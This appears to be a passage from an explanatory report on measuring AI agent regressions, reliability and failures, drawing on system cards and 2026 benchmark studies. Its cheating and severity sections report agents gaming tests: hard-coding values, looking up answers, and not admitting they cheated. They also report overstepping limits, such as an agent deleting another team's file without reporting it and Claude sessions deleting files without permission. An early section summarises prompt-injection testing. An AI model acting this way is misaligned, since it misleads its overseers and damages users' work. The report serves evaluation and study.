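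The Opus 4.7 card has two examples, and Anthropic explains the problem in both. One is a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.6, so they were likely to work better on that model than on any other. Anthropic therefore warned against reading much into the difference between the two Opus versions and compared Opus 4.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. Without extra safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 54% of the 148 test environments, and against Opus 4.7 in 4%.

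The other example uses real coding sessions in which a Claude model did something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut each session just before that step and let each model choose the next action. Models were more likely to misbehave when continuing their own sessions than another model's, so Anthropic relied on sessions from a third model. In those sessions, Opus 4.7 was less destructive than Opus 4.6 but more destructive than Mythos Preview.

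The same card reports a regression that a test of known failures would have missed. In a small number of conversations, mostly in Simplified Chinese, Opus 4.7 presented the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen as undisputed. Anthropic had not seen this in Opus 4.6 and called it a regression. The regression appears in the detailed discussion of the safety audit but not in the key findings listed at the start of the chapter.

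Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to compare a draft of that chapter with internal discussions. The model wrote that the chapter was a fair account, but that a few points in the summary were milder than in the detailed sections. Anthropic broadly agreed with the model's description of the assessment's limitations. Mythos Preview is not an independent reviewer, because Anthropic made it, but comparing the summary with the body is a useful check that a person could also make.

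### Where Anthropic puts the bad news

Anthropic's summaries are more open about safety losses than about capability losses. In the Opus 4.7 launch post, Anthropic admits that the model is "modestly weaker" in one respect, its tendency to give too much detail in advice on using controlled drugs more safely. By contrast, readers had to go about 195 pages into the Opus 4.7 card to find the MRCR result. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which offers shorter summaries, refers readers to section 8 of the card for the model's benchmark results.

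The summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good example of early disclosure but also shows its limits. Anthropic reports "some regressions" in how the model responds to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and says that changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own app, largely dealt with them. A system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. Companies that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they get the regressions without the fix unless they make similar changes.

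Whether a result counts as a regression can also depend on which predecessor it is compared with. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Its scores on the coding and computer-use tests were between theirs, so it did worse than one and better than the other. A customer moving from the more resistant model needs to know about the loss.

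Cybersecurity results are even harder to sort into gains and losses, because a more capable model helps both defenders and attackers. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the models match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on "almost all" of the tests in the card. These capability gains also call for stronger safeguards, so safeguard results need a separate comparison.

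Disclosure in a system card may not reach the person affected. Fable 5 originally had a safeguard that detected requests related to developing frontier language models and made the model less effective without telling the user. The system card described this policy, but Willison (2026) recounts that it caused an outcry, and that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Anthropic then revised the card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. An engineer who got a poor answer under the original policy could not have known whether the model was deliberately restricted or lacked the ability. If a model performs worse only on certain requests, users need to be told when it happens.

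Anthropic also records corrections to its cards, and these can affect comparisons. It lowered Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. That change is tiny compared with the gap of more than four points between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Six days after publishing the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. This correction could matter more, because early readers would have misjudged how many tokens the model could use to get its score.

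The best practice in these documents is to test the previous model again. When reporting results for Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised Opus 4.6's score on a cybersecurity benchmark from 66.6 to 73.8 after improving the test's settings, which made the comparison fairer and the new model's gain smaller. On its page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports measuring Opus 5 at 29.0% on a science benchmark, compared with 30.0% on the public leaderboard, and gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points. This shows readers that Anthropic's set-up did not put the old model at a clear disadvantage.

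### Losses without a new model

A product can get worse between releases even if the model's weights stay the same. In April 2026, Anthropic published a post-mortem on a decline in the quality of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic attributed the decline to a lower default effort setting, a bug that affected the agent's memory, and a change to the system prompt.

The memory bug shows how a small change can escape testing. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. The software should have done this once per session, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

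An ordinary benchmark would probably miss this bug because it runs each task from start to finish without an hour's break. It would also miss a new default effort level if the evaluator sets the level explicitly, or a change to Claude Code's system prompt if the test uses another scaffold. Changing the default matters more when a model's progress is uneven across effort levels. duellab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve* found that Opus 4.7 was slightly better than 4.6 overall and at the lowest and highest of three effort settings, but worse at the middle one.

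To catch such losses, a developer can run a fixed set of tasks through the finished product every day, with default settings and some long pauses. Small declines would still take time to detect. With 100 tasks a day and a success rate of 74%, one day's score has a standard error of 4.4 points. The memory bug lasted 15 days. The difference between the average scores for the 15 days before a change and the 15 days after it would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the check could reliably detect a five-point fall but would often miss a two-point fall.

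Even without the bug, the change would have been worse for people who leave a session open overnight and expect to continue with its full history. Developers should therefore announce such changes when they make them, even those they consider improvements.

### The fields of a regression notice

An adequate notice gives customers enough information to decide whether the loss affects them and what to do about it. It belongs in the release announcement, next to the gains, with a link to the detailed results. The developer in the running example could fill it in like this:

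| Field | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| What got worse | Spreadsheet tasks |
| Versions compared | The new version and the one it replaces, each with its exact identifier and test date |
| Size of the change | 10 tasks lost and 1 gained out of 200, a fall of 4.5 points |
| Evidence against chance | A 0.6% probability of at least 10 losses among 11 changed tasks, tested as one of five planned comparisons |
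| Settings | The same scaffold, effort level and token budget for both versions, with any differences listed |
| Type of loss | Capability, with safety losses in a separate notice |
| Cause | Unknown, with the explanations tested so far |
| Who is affected | Users of the app and customers who build on the model |
| Workaround | Send spreadsheet work to the old version, with the date when it will no longer be available |
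| Future of the test | Kept for at least the next three releases |
| Corrections | A dated list of changes to the notice |

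## Measuring how failures fall across tasks and repeated runs

Suppose that two systems each succeed 80% of the time. The steady system always fails the same fifth of the tasks, while the erratic system has a one-in-five chance of failing on any task. One run of a large suite would give both a score of about 80%. Five runs per task tell them apart:

| | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
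| Average success rate (pass@1) | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

A programmer who can discard bad drafts would again want a high pass@k, and would therefore choose the erratic system. A company that runs the same reports unattended every weekday would prefer the steady one, because staff can write the 20% of reports that it always gets wrong. Both systems have the same 80% chance of success on a single attempt at an unfamiliar job.

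### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If a system solves a task in c of n runs, the usual estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k is the share that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

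*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a task with no observed success may still be solvable. If the true success rate is 10%, five runs will all fail 59% of the time. *Bank-World* (2026) adds that pass^k predicts future runs only if the runs are independent and the configuration stays fixed. Five runs on the same afternoon may share a slow server, so spreading them over several days is safer.

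Real systems differ as much as the two invented ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. They counted a run as a success only if it left the company's database in the right state (a few tasks also had requirements for the final reply). These are four of the models:

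| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks solved in some runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have average scores within a point of each other, but the number of tasks solved in every run was more than three times as high for Astra.

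These counts are easier to interpret than the published pass^20 scores. Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 0.36. This gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, although it solved only 25.2% of tasks every time. For Claude Opus 5, the published 47.5% equals the share of tasks it solved every time, so Li and colleagues probably used a different formula for that model.

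A model that is more consistent across runs isn't necessarily the better choice for a single attempt. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five runs at each of 100 coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks and in at least one run on 36, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned them in all five on 9 tasks and in at least one on 47. The paper suggests Opus 5.5 for users who can check several attempts, and Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of all its runs and Astra in 23.4%, so Astra is no better for one attempt at an unfamiliar task. Its consistency helps people who repeat the same tasks or know which ones it does well.

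### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, tested whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. The team ran 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

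The team tested each agent in five ways:

1. It ran every task five times under the same conditions, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed this.
2. It gave the agent five reworded versions of each task, which GPT-4o had written in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.
3. It injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls.
4. It changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.
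5. After each task, it asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

A language model also checked the transcripts for broken rules and rated the harm, which the team reports separately.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. The steady system would score 1. The erratic system's true value is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

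Using only five runs inflates this measure. A task with a 50% success rate should score 0, but five runs can never split evenly between success and failure, and its average score is 0.2. In general, a system with a true consistency of C scores C + (1 − C) / K on average over K runs, so the erratic system would score about 0.49 with five runs. An evaluator can remove the bias by calculating (K × score − 1) / (K − 1), which lowers a published five-run score of 0.85 to about 0.81. This correction doesn't change the order of agents tested with the same number of runs, but a five-run score isn't comparable with a 20-run score without it.

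The preprint's formula was worse because it gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, as Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. Consistency scores from early coverage of the study are therefore out of date.

Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the tasks lowers accuracy from 60% to 54%, robustness is 0.9. Because this ratio compares totals, it doesn't show new failures on some tasks that are offset by new successes on others.

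For calibration, the team sorts the runs into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate − average confidence|,

where n_b is the number of runs in group b and N is the total. If an agent states 90% confidence on half its runs and succeeds on 70% of them, and states 50% on the other half and succeeds on 50%, its calibration is 1 − (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0), or 0.9. An agent that says 80% every time and succeeds 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help anyone pick out the failures. Discrimination covers this with the AUROC of the stated confidence.

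The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency includes whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources on each run. Robustness covers how well the agent handles faults and changes in format or wording. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's stated confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

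### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nothing on GAIA. The tracker's table shows where the progress was missing:

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Range over all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 16.7–80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.87 |
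| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55–0.87 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54–0.75 |

Calibration improved most, but discrimination did not improve, and even the most accurate agent's confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

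The formula partly explains the small rise in outcome consistency. An agent that fails everything scores a perfect 1, so a weak agent can start with a high score that falls as it begins to solve tasks occasionally. Pass^5 doesn't have this problem, because consistent failure counts as 0.

The overall reliability score and accuracy are also on different scales, so comparing the sizes of their increases reveals little. Across the 15 agents, the two correlate at about 0.9, and a ten-point increase in accuracy is associated with an increase of roughly 0.03 in the reliability score. Accuracy therefore predicts an agent's reliability rank quite well, but it leaves large differences unexplained on individual measures such as discrimination.

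The high scores for handling faults deserve some doubt. In the published procedure, the software that injected each fault also retried the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about one fault in ten would have reached the agent, affecting roughly 2% of all tool calls. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test in which up to 60% of calls failed or stalled. The share of tasks that models solved at least once in three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved all three times fell sharply.

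The scores for rewording may be too low, since the team filtered GPT-4o's versions only by length. If some versions lost a detail, any resulting failures would count against the agent.

### Objections and replies

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and Rabanser and colleagues agree that these two cover a small part of real work. A review on the preprint-commenting site PREreview adds that neither benchmark comes from a field such as medicine or law, where reliability matters most. On τ-bench, a single task also accounts for almost four points of the score.

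They also tested the 15 models with only one scaffold for each of the two benchmarks, and they accept that other scaffolds could produce very different reliability profiles. This is a serious limit because companies often improve reliability through the scaffold, for example by adding retries or a human check.

PREreview also objects to the equal weights in the overall score. The team advises users to look at the measures that matter for their own work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) goes further by using no overall score and having evaluators set a minimum for each measure before the runs. PREreview objects to the use of self-reported confidence as well. The team replies that asking the agent is the only method open to ordinary users of closed models, who cannot see a model's internal probabilities. That reason justifies testing self-reported confidence, but other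 methods might predict failure better.

A more basic objection, that enough capability makes reliability redundant, holds only for perfect accuracy, according to Rabanser and colleagues. An agent that is always right is also always consistent, but two equally accurate agents that sometimes fail can differ as much as the steady and erratic systems do. In *New Paper*, their essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the threshold for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy and doubt that current agents are on course to reach it.

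I think this reply understates the objection. An agent with 95% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.81, and one with 99% accuracy must have at least 0.96, so high accuracy largely guarantees consistency. But at 99% accuracy, a company with 10,000 jobs a day still has 100 failures to find, and consistency scores don't show which jobs failed.

Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use. The team suggests leaving out any measure that conflicts with the system's purpose.

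### Evidence from later models

Agents are still inconsistent in newer results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. The average moved by at most 0.03 because the changes almost cancelled out. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

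These gaps don't show that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, and some newer evidence suggests otherwise. In Li and colleagues' results, average success rose from 46.3% for GPT-5.2 to 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs rose from 44 to 231. Most of that increase came after GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released between them and solved 82. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton measures to five OpenAI coding agents and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

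Those five agents were still very underconfident. They succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, so their calibration could not have been above 0.39. By contrast, most of the agents in the Princeton study were heavily overconfident on τ-bench.

The claim that reliability has barely improved therefore looks too strong for some 2026 models, at least on consistency. The evidence that agents often cannot tell when they have failed has held up better.

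### Presenting the distribution

The most useful single chart is a histogram of success rates per task. In the running example, the new version solves 740 of 1,000 tasks. Suppose that it always solves 580, never solves 220, and has an 80% chance on each of the other 200. Five runs would give roughly the first column of results below. The other column shows a system with a 74% chance on every task:

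| Successes in five runs | New version | Same 74% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 646 tasks | 222 tasks |
| 4 | 82 | 390 |
| 3 | 41 | 274 |
| 2 | 10 | 96 |
| 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 0 | 220 | 1 |

In a typical run, the new version fails 260 tasks, including 220 that it never solves and 40 that it usually solves. Retrying could fix most of the 40 but none of the 220. The top row should be read with some caution, because about 66 of the 646 tasks are ones the new version sometimes fails.

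In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5.1 had the overall score that varied least from run to run among the seven models, with a margin of error of 0.4 points, but its results within tasks varied the most. Only a per-task chart would show that variation. The models' margins of error were 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points from repeating the runs, so adding tasks would have reduced the uncertainty more than adding runs.

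A breakdown by domain shows where the failures are. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly tied overall in Li and colleagues' study, but they failed in different places:

| Domain | Claude Opus 5, runs failed | GPT-5.4, runs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 19% | 24% |
| Travel | 50% | 32% |
| Car insurance | 34% | 37% |
| Bank IT support | 29% | 35% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 34% | 45% |

A travel company would have good reason to choose GPT-5.4 despite its slightly lower average.

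An evaluator who breaks results down by difficulty should set the levels before the runs, for example by the number of steps a task needs. Grouping tasks by how often the tested system failed them would guarantee that failure rates rise with difficulty. Rabanser and colleagues used GAIA's three published levels. Accuracy fell on harder tasks, as expected, but consistency rose for some models and fell for others, partly because a system that fails nearly every hard task is consistent. Resource use generally became less predictable, and Gemini and Claude models took many more actions on hard tasks.

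An evaluator can test whether a system's stated confidence predicts success by sorting the runs by confidence and plotting the success rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. If confidence is informative, the curve starts high and falls towards the overall average. A company could then accept the confident results and have staff check the rest. On τ-bench, the curves for most models in the Princeton study looked no better than random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The team asked for confidence after each task, so the results are relevant to choosing which work to check. Choosing which tasks to give the system would require a prediction before it starts.

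### Why copies of one model fail together

Some users try to remove errors by running several copies of a model and taking a majority vote. With five copies of the erratic system, the majority is right 94% of the time. Five copies of the steady system all fail on the same fifth of the tasks, so the vote is still right 80% of the time.

In the running example, a vote among five copies of the new version would raise its score from 74% to about 77%. Adding more copies could never raise it above 78%, because they would all fail the same 220 tasks. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right only 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of five copies is right 32% of the time.

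The strength of this effect depends on ρ, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks and not from luck between runs. For averaging out errors on a given task, n copies are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* measured ρ at 0.78 for a Claude Sonnet agent. At that value, 100 copies are worth about 1.3 independent systems.

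Shared failures also cause losses all at once. If 1,000 airline customers make the same unusual refund request, the erratic system will get about 200 of them wrong, while the steady system will get either none or all 1,000 wrong. Rabanser and colleagues warn that when agents pass work to one another, one agent's invented fact can become a premise for the next, and a checker with the same blind spot is unlikely to catch it.

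Using different models helps only to the extent that they fail on different tasks. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' study, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42, and their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks. Yet both scored below 60% on 20 tasks, and all seven models scored between 2% and 3% on the hardest task. If two models each fail 20% of tasks, the share that both fail could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, so a company that wants one to check the other has to measure the overlap on its own work.

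## Classifying failures by cause and severity

In the running example, repeated runs show which of the new version's 260 failures are likely to recur. But a developer also needs to know their causes to fix them, and a customer needs to know how much damage they would do. To learn either, someone has to read the logs, which record each run's instructions, actions and grading.

### A procedure for sorting failures

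1. Collect every failed run, along with a random sample of the successful ones.
2. Set aside failures that the system did not cause, such as those from a wrong answer key or a crashed test machine.
3. Read a sample of the rest, perhaps 50, and write a list of categories, each with a definition and an example.
4. Have two graders label every remaining failure without seeing each other's labels.
5. Measure how often they agree, and let a third grader settle the disagreements. If the log doesn't reveal a cause, the label is "unclear".
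6. Publish the number of failures in each category, including "unclear", and the category of each failed task.

Suppose that 30 of the 260 failures drop out at step 2 and that the graders agree on 184 of the other 230, or 80%. Some of this agreement is luck. If they would agree on 30% by labelling at random with the same mix of categories, the usual correction, called kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

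A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A low value often means that the categories overlap, so the evaluator should rewrite the definitions and redo the labelling.

In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators independently labelled the actions of agents that operate a computer, reached a κ of 0.84, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), who looked for the decisive error in each failed run, saw the labels of three language models before choosing their own. This saves time when runs on coding tasks average 120 steps, but people tend to follow a plausible suggestion, so any agreement between the annotators would partly reflect the models' influence.

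Without an "unclear" category, graders have to guess, and their guesses can inflate whichever category seems most familiar. Zero counts are also worth publishing because they show readers that someone looked for those errors. *SEATauBench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark in Southeast Asian languages, lists a count for every error tag, including an "Other" tag that graders hardly used and an "Interruption Error" tag with no cases in some tests.

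### The three-part test for a breakdown

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, require a failure breakdown to name its categories, give a count for each, and tie the failures to tasks or classes of tasks. Three of the 12 papers fully passed, four passed in part and five failed. A single auditor scored each paper once, so a second auditor might score a paper or two differently.

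The SWE-bench paper, for instance, observes that models tend to write primitive Python code. This is useful, but it fails the test because readers can't tell how many failures it explains. AgentBench was the only one of the eight agent benchmarks to pass. It sorts runs by whether they completed, exceeded the model's context limit, gave output in an invalid format, attempted an invalid action or reached the turn limit, and it gives figures for each of its eight environments. Software can assign these labels, so graders have little to disagree about. But the labels describe only how a run ended, and a run can reach the turn limit because of a bad plan, a missing tool or a slow website.

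Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniaBench*, try to identify deeper causes. Their benchmark tests general agents in 354 domains, and they ran models on 644 of its harder tasks. They report these shares of errors for Claude Opus 4.7. The last column converts them into counts, assuming one error for each of the roughly 295 tasks the model failed:

| Category | Share of errors | Approximate count |
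|---|---|---|
| Planning and breaking down the task | 36.7% | 108 |
| Violating a constraint | 16.5% | 49 |
| Other reasoning errors | 0.6% | 2 |
| Too little reflection, giving up early and similar | 31.0% | 91 |
| Everything else, including tool-use errors | 15.2% | 45 |

A failed run can contain several errors, so the real error counts may be higher. Shen and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle more with planning and self-correction than with using tools. The figures support this for Opus 4.7, but other models may fail differently. The label "too little reflection" is also much harder to apply consistently than "invalid format".

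Recording which task each failure occurred on can reveal a cause that no list of categories would include. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents judged whether each of 2,737 software security warnings was real. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Grouping the failures by project showed that 265 of the 574 came from a single code repository. That repository is the place to start reducing these errors, whether the fault lies in the agents or in the answer key.

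### False failures and false successes

The best-known case of bad grading is τ-bench, where 24 of the 50 airline tasks had errors such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A perfect agent could therefore have scored as little as 52% on the full set. Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy was clearly higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Calibration was also better, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong looks overconfident. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a good agent is marked wrong every time it attempts a task with a wrong answer key.

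*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) found that errors and ambiguities in these tasks had understated the pass^5 of leading agents by nearly 50%. Some of the errors came from the language model that simulates the customer. If its script says to keep a reservation but it asks for a refund, the agent can fail even if it makes no mistakes.

Conflicting instructions also cause false failures. AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. One scaffold instead told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the grader marked the explanation wrong.

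If an evaluator looks for scoring mistakes only among the failures, corrections can only raise the score. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that some successes came from shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On benchmarks for reproducing research and writing scientific code, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their programs to pass the tests. One inserted "reasonable" constants into a script and then reported success.

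How to handle a failure depends on its cause. If a task is faulty, evaluators should remove it from the suite for both the old and new versions of the model, including any successes on it. If the test machine crashed, they should repeat the run. They should put refusals in a separate category, because a refusal leaves the customer's work undone but is weak evidence of whether the model could have done it.

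### Errors that are not causes

An error that appears in most failed runs may appear in most successful ones too. Kapoor and colleagues searched 1,634 logs for three kinds of error. The first figure in each cell is the share of failed runs that contained the error, and the second is the share of successful runs:

| Error in the log | AssistantBench | CORE-Bench | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool call | 32% / 25% | 90% / 84% | 98% / 100% |
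| Broken instruction | 67% / 45% | 63% / 28% | 10.5% / 0% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 56% / 2% | 40% / 11% | 44% / 28% |

On SciCode, failed tool calls rarely decided the outcome. They occurred in 98% of failed runs but also in every successful run, where success meant solving any part of the task. Counting errors only in failed runs would make them look like the cause of 98% of failures. Breaking instructions is a more likely cause of failure on CORE-Bench, where it was more than twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones.

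The large contrast for obstacles on AssistantBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the definition of an obstacle required the run to have ended without a final answer, and a successful run could hardly meet that condition.

To establish what caused a failure, an evaluator would have to go back to the error, correct it and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues could not afford this, and they acknowledge that fixing one error may only expose the next. Testing causes is still feasible for a few important categories of failure. If a developer thinks a missing tool caused 20 failures, they can rerun those tasks with the tool to see how many its absence explains.

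### Counting cheating separately

Most failures lower a score, but cheating can raise it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating (for example, looking up a published solution). Explicitly banning cheating and listing the forbidden behaviours reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. In an earlier review of 40 cybersecurity tasks, NIST found only three cases of cheating by GPT-5, one by o3 and none by the other models. Newer models, different tools or a stricter definition of cheating could explain the difference, so a cheating rate should be reported with its test conditions, like any other score.

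Cheating can also distort the comparison between two versions. Suppose the developer in the running example reads a random 100 of the new version's 740 successes and finds five that relied on a shortcut. That suggests about 37 of the 740 did, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 83. If the old version never cheated, removing 37 successes would shrink the gain from 4 points to 0.3. The developer therefore has to check both versions for shortcuts.

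The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each model, the tracker measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

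The average does not show whether an agent always cheats in one scenario or occasionally in all 25, so the results for each scenario matter. The rate also depends on how many shortcuts the scenarios offer, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% does not mean that 62.8% of its successes on other benchmarks are false.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a grader, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. This would be serious even if nobody were scoring the run, so an evaluator should rate the harm of such runs as well as count them.

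Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Evaluators should publish the pass rate, the pass rate without cheating, and the share of all runs in which the agent tried to cheat, including failed attempts.

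### Scoring severity

Web benchmarks commonly give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card number. Rabanser and colleagues score the difference with a formula from risk analysis:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × expected severity of a violation).

A violation is a breach of a rule the evaluator set in advance. For τ-bench, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, identity checks and attempts to get around company policy. A language model rated each violation as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1), and a run with several violations got the rating of the worst one. If 4% of runs break a rule and every breach is low, the safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. The formula includes successful runs because an agent can complete a booking and still charge the wrong card.

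The Princeton team left safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the score's three parts and causes harm of the highest severity in 1% of runs. Its safety score would be 0.99, so adding safety as an equal fourth part would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. The team recommends treating safety as a separate requirement.

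Multiplying chance by harm also hides how bad the worst case is, even if the harm is measured accurately in dollars:

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when it fails | $10 | $100,000 |
| Chance of failure per job | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected loss per job | $1 | $1 |
| Likely result over 1,000 jobs | A loss of about $1,000 | A 99% chance of no loss, and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 or more |

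A small business could treat P's losses as a running cost, but one failure by Q might bankrupt it. The Princeton scale shrinks such differences further, because it counts four low-severity violations the same as one high-severity violation. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of failures at each level of severity and describe the worst.

Severity levels are easier to apply if they describe consequences. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, sorts 3,607 users' reports of misbehaving agents into no real damage (1,468), recoverable loss (1,373), real cost to recover (618), and irreversible or critical harm (121), with 27 left unrated. The reports are unverified, a language model labelled them, and people are more likely to post about dramatic incidents, so the counts don't measure how often such harm happens. The four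 definitions are still a good starting point for a severity scale.

How much harm an error does also depends on the field. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) tests whether models notice when a pilot repeats an air traffic controller's instruction incorrectly, and gives each example a risk level from correct to extreme. This kind of rating requires experts, because two errors that look equally small to an outsider can have very different consequences. When levels are ordered, weighted κ penalises a disagreement between low and extreme more than one between neighbouring levels.

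For the 230 real failures in the running example, the result might look like this:

| Cause | No damage | Recoverable loss | Severe harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the instructions | 70 | 14 | 0 | 84 |
| Planned badly or gave up early | 68 | 3 | 0 | 71 |
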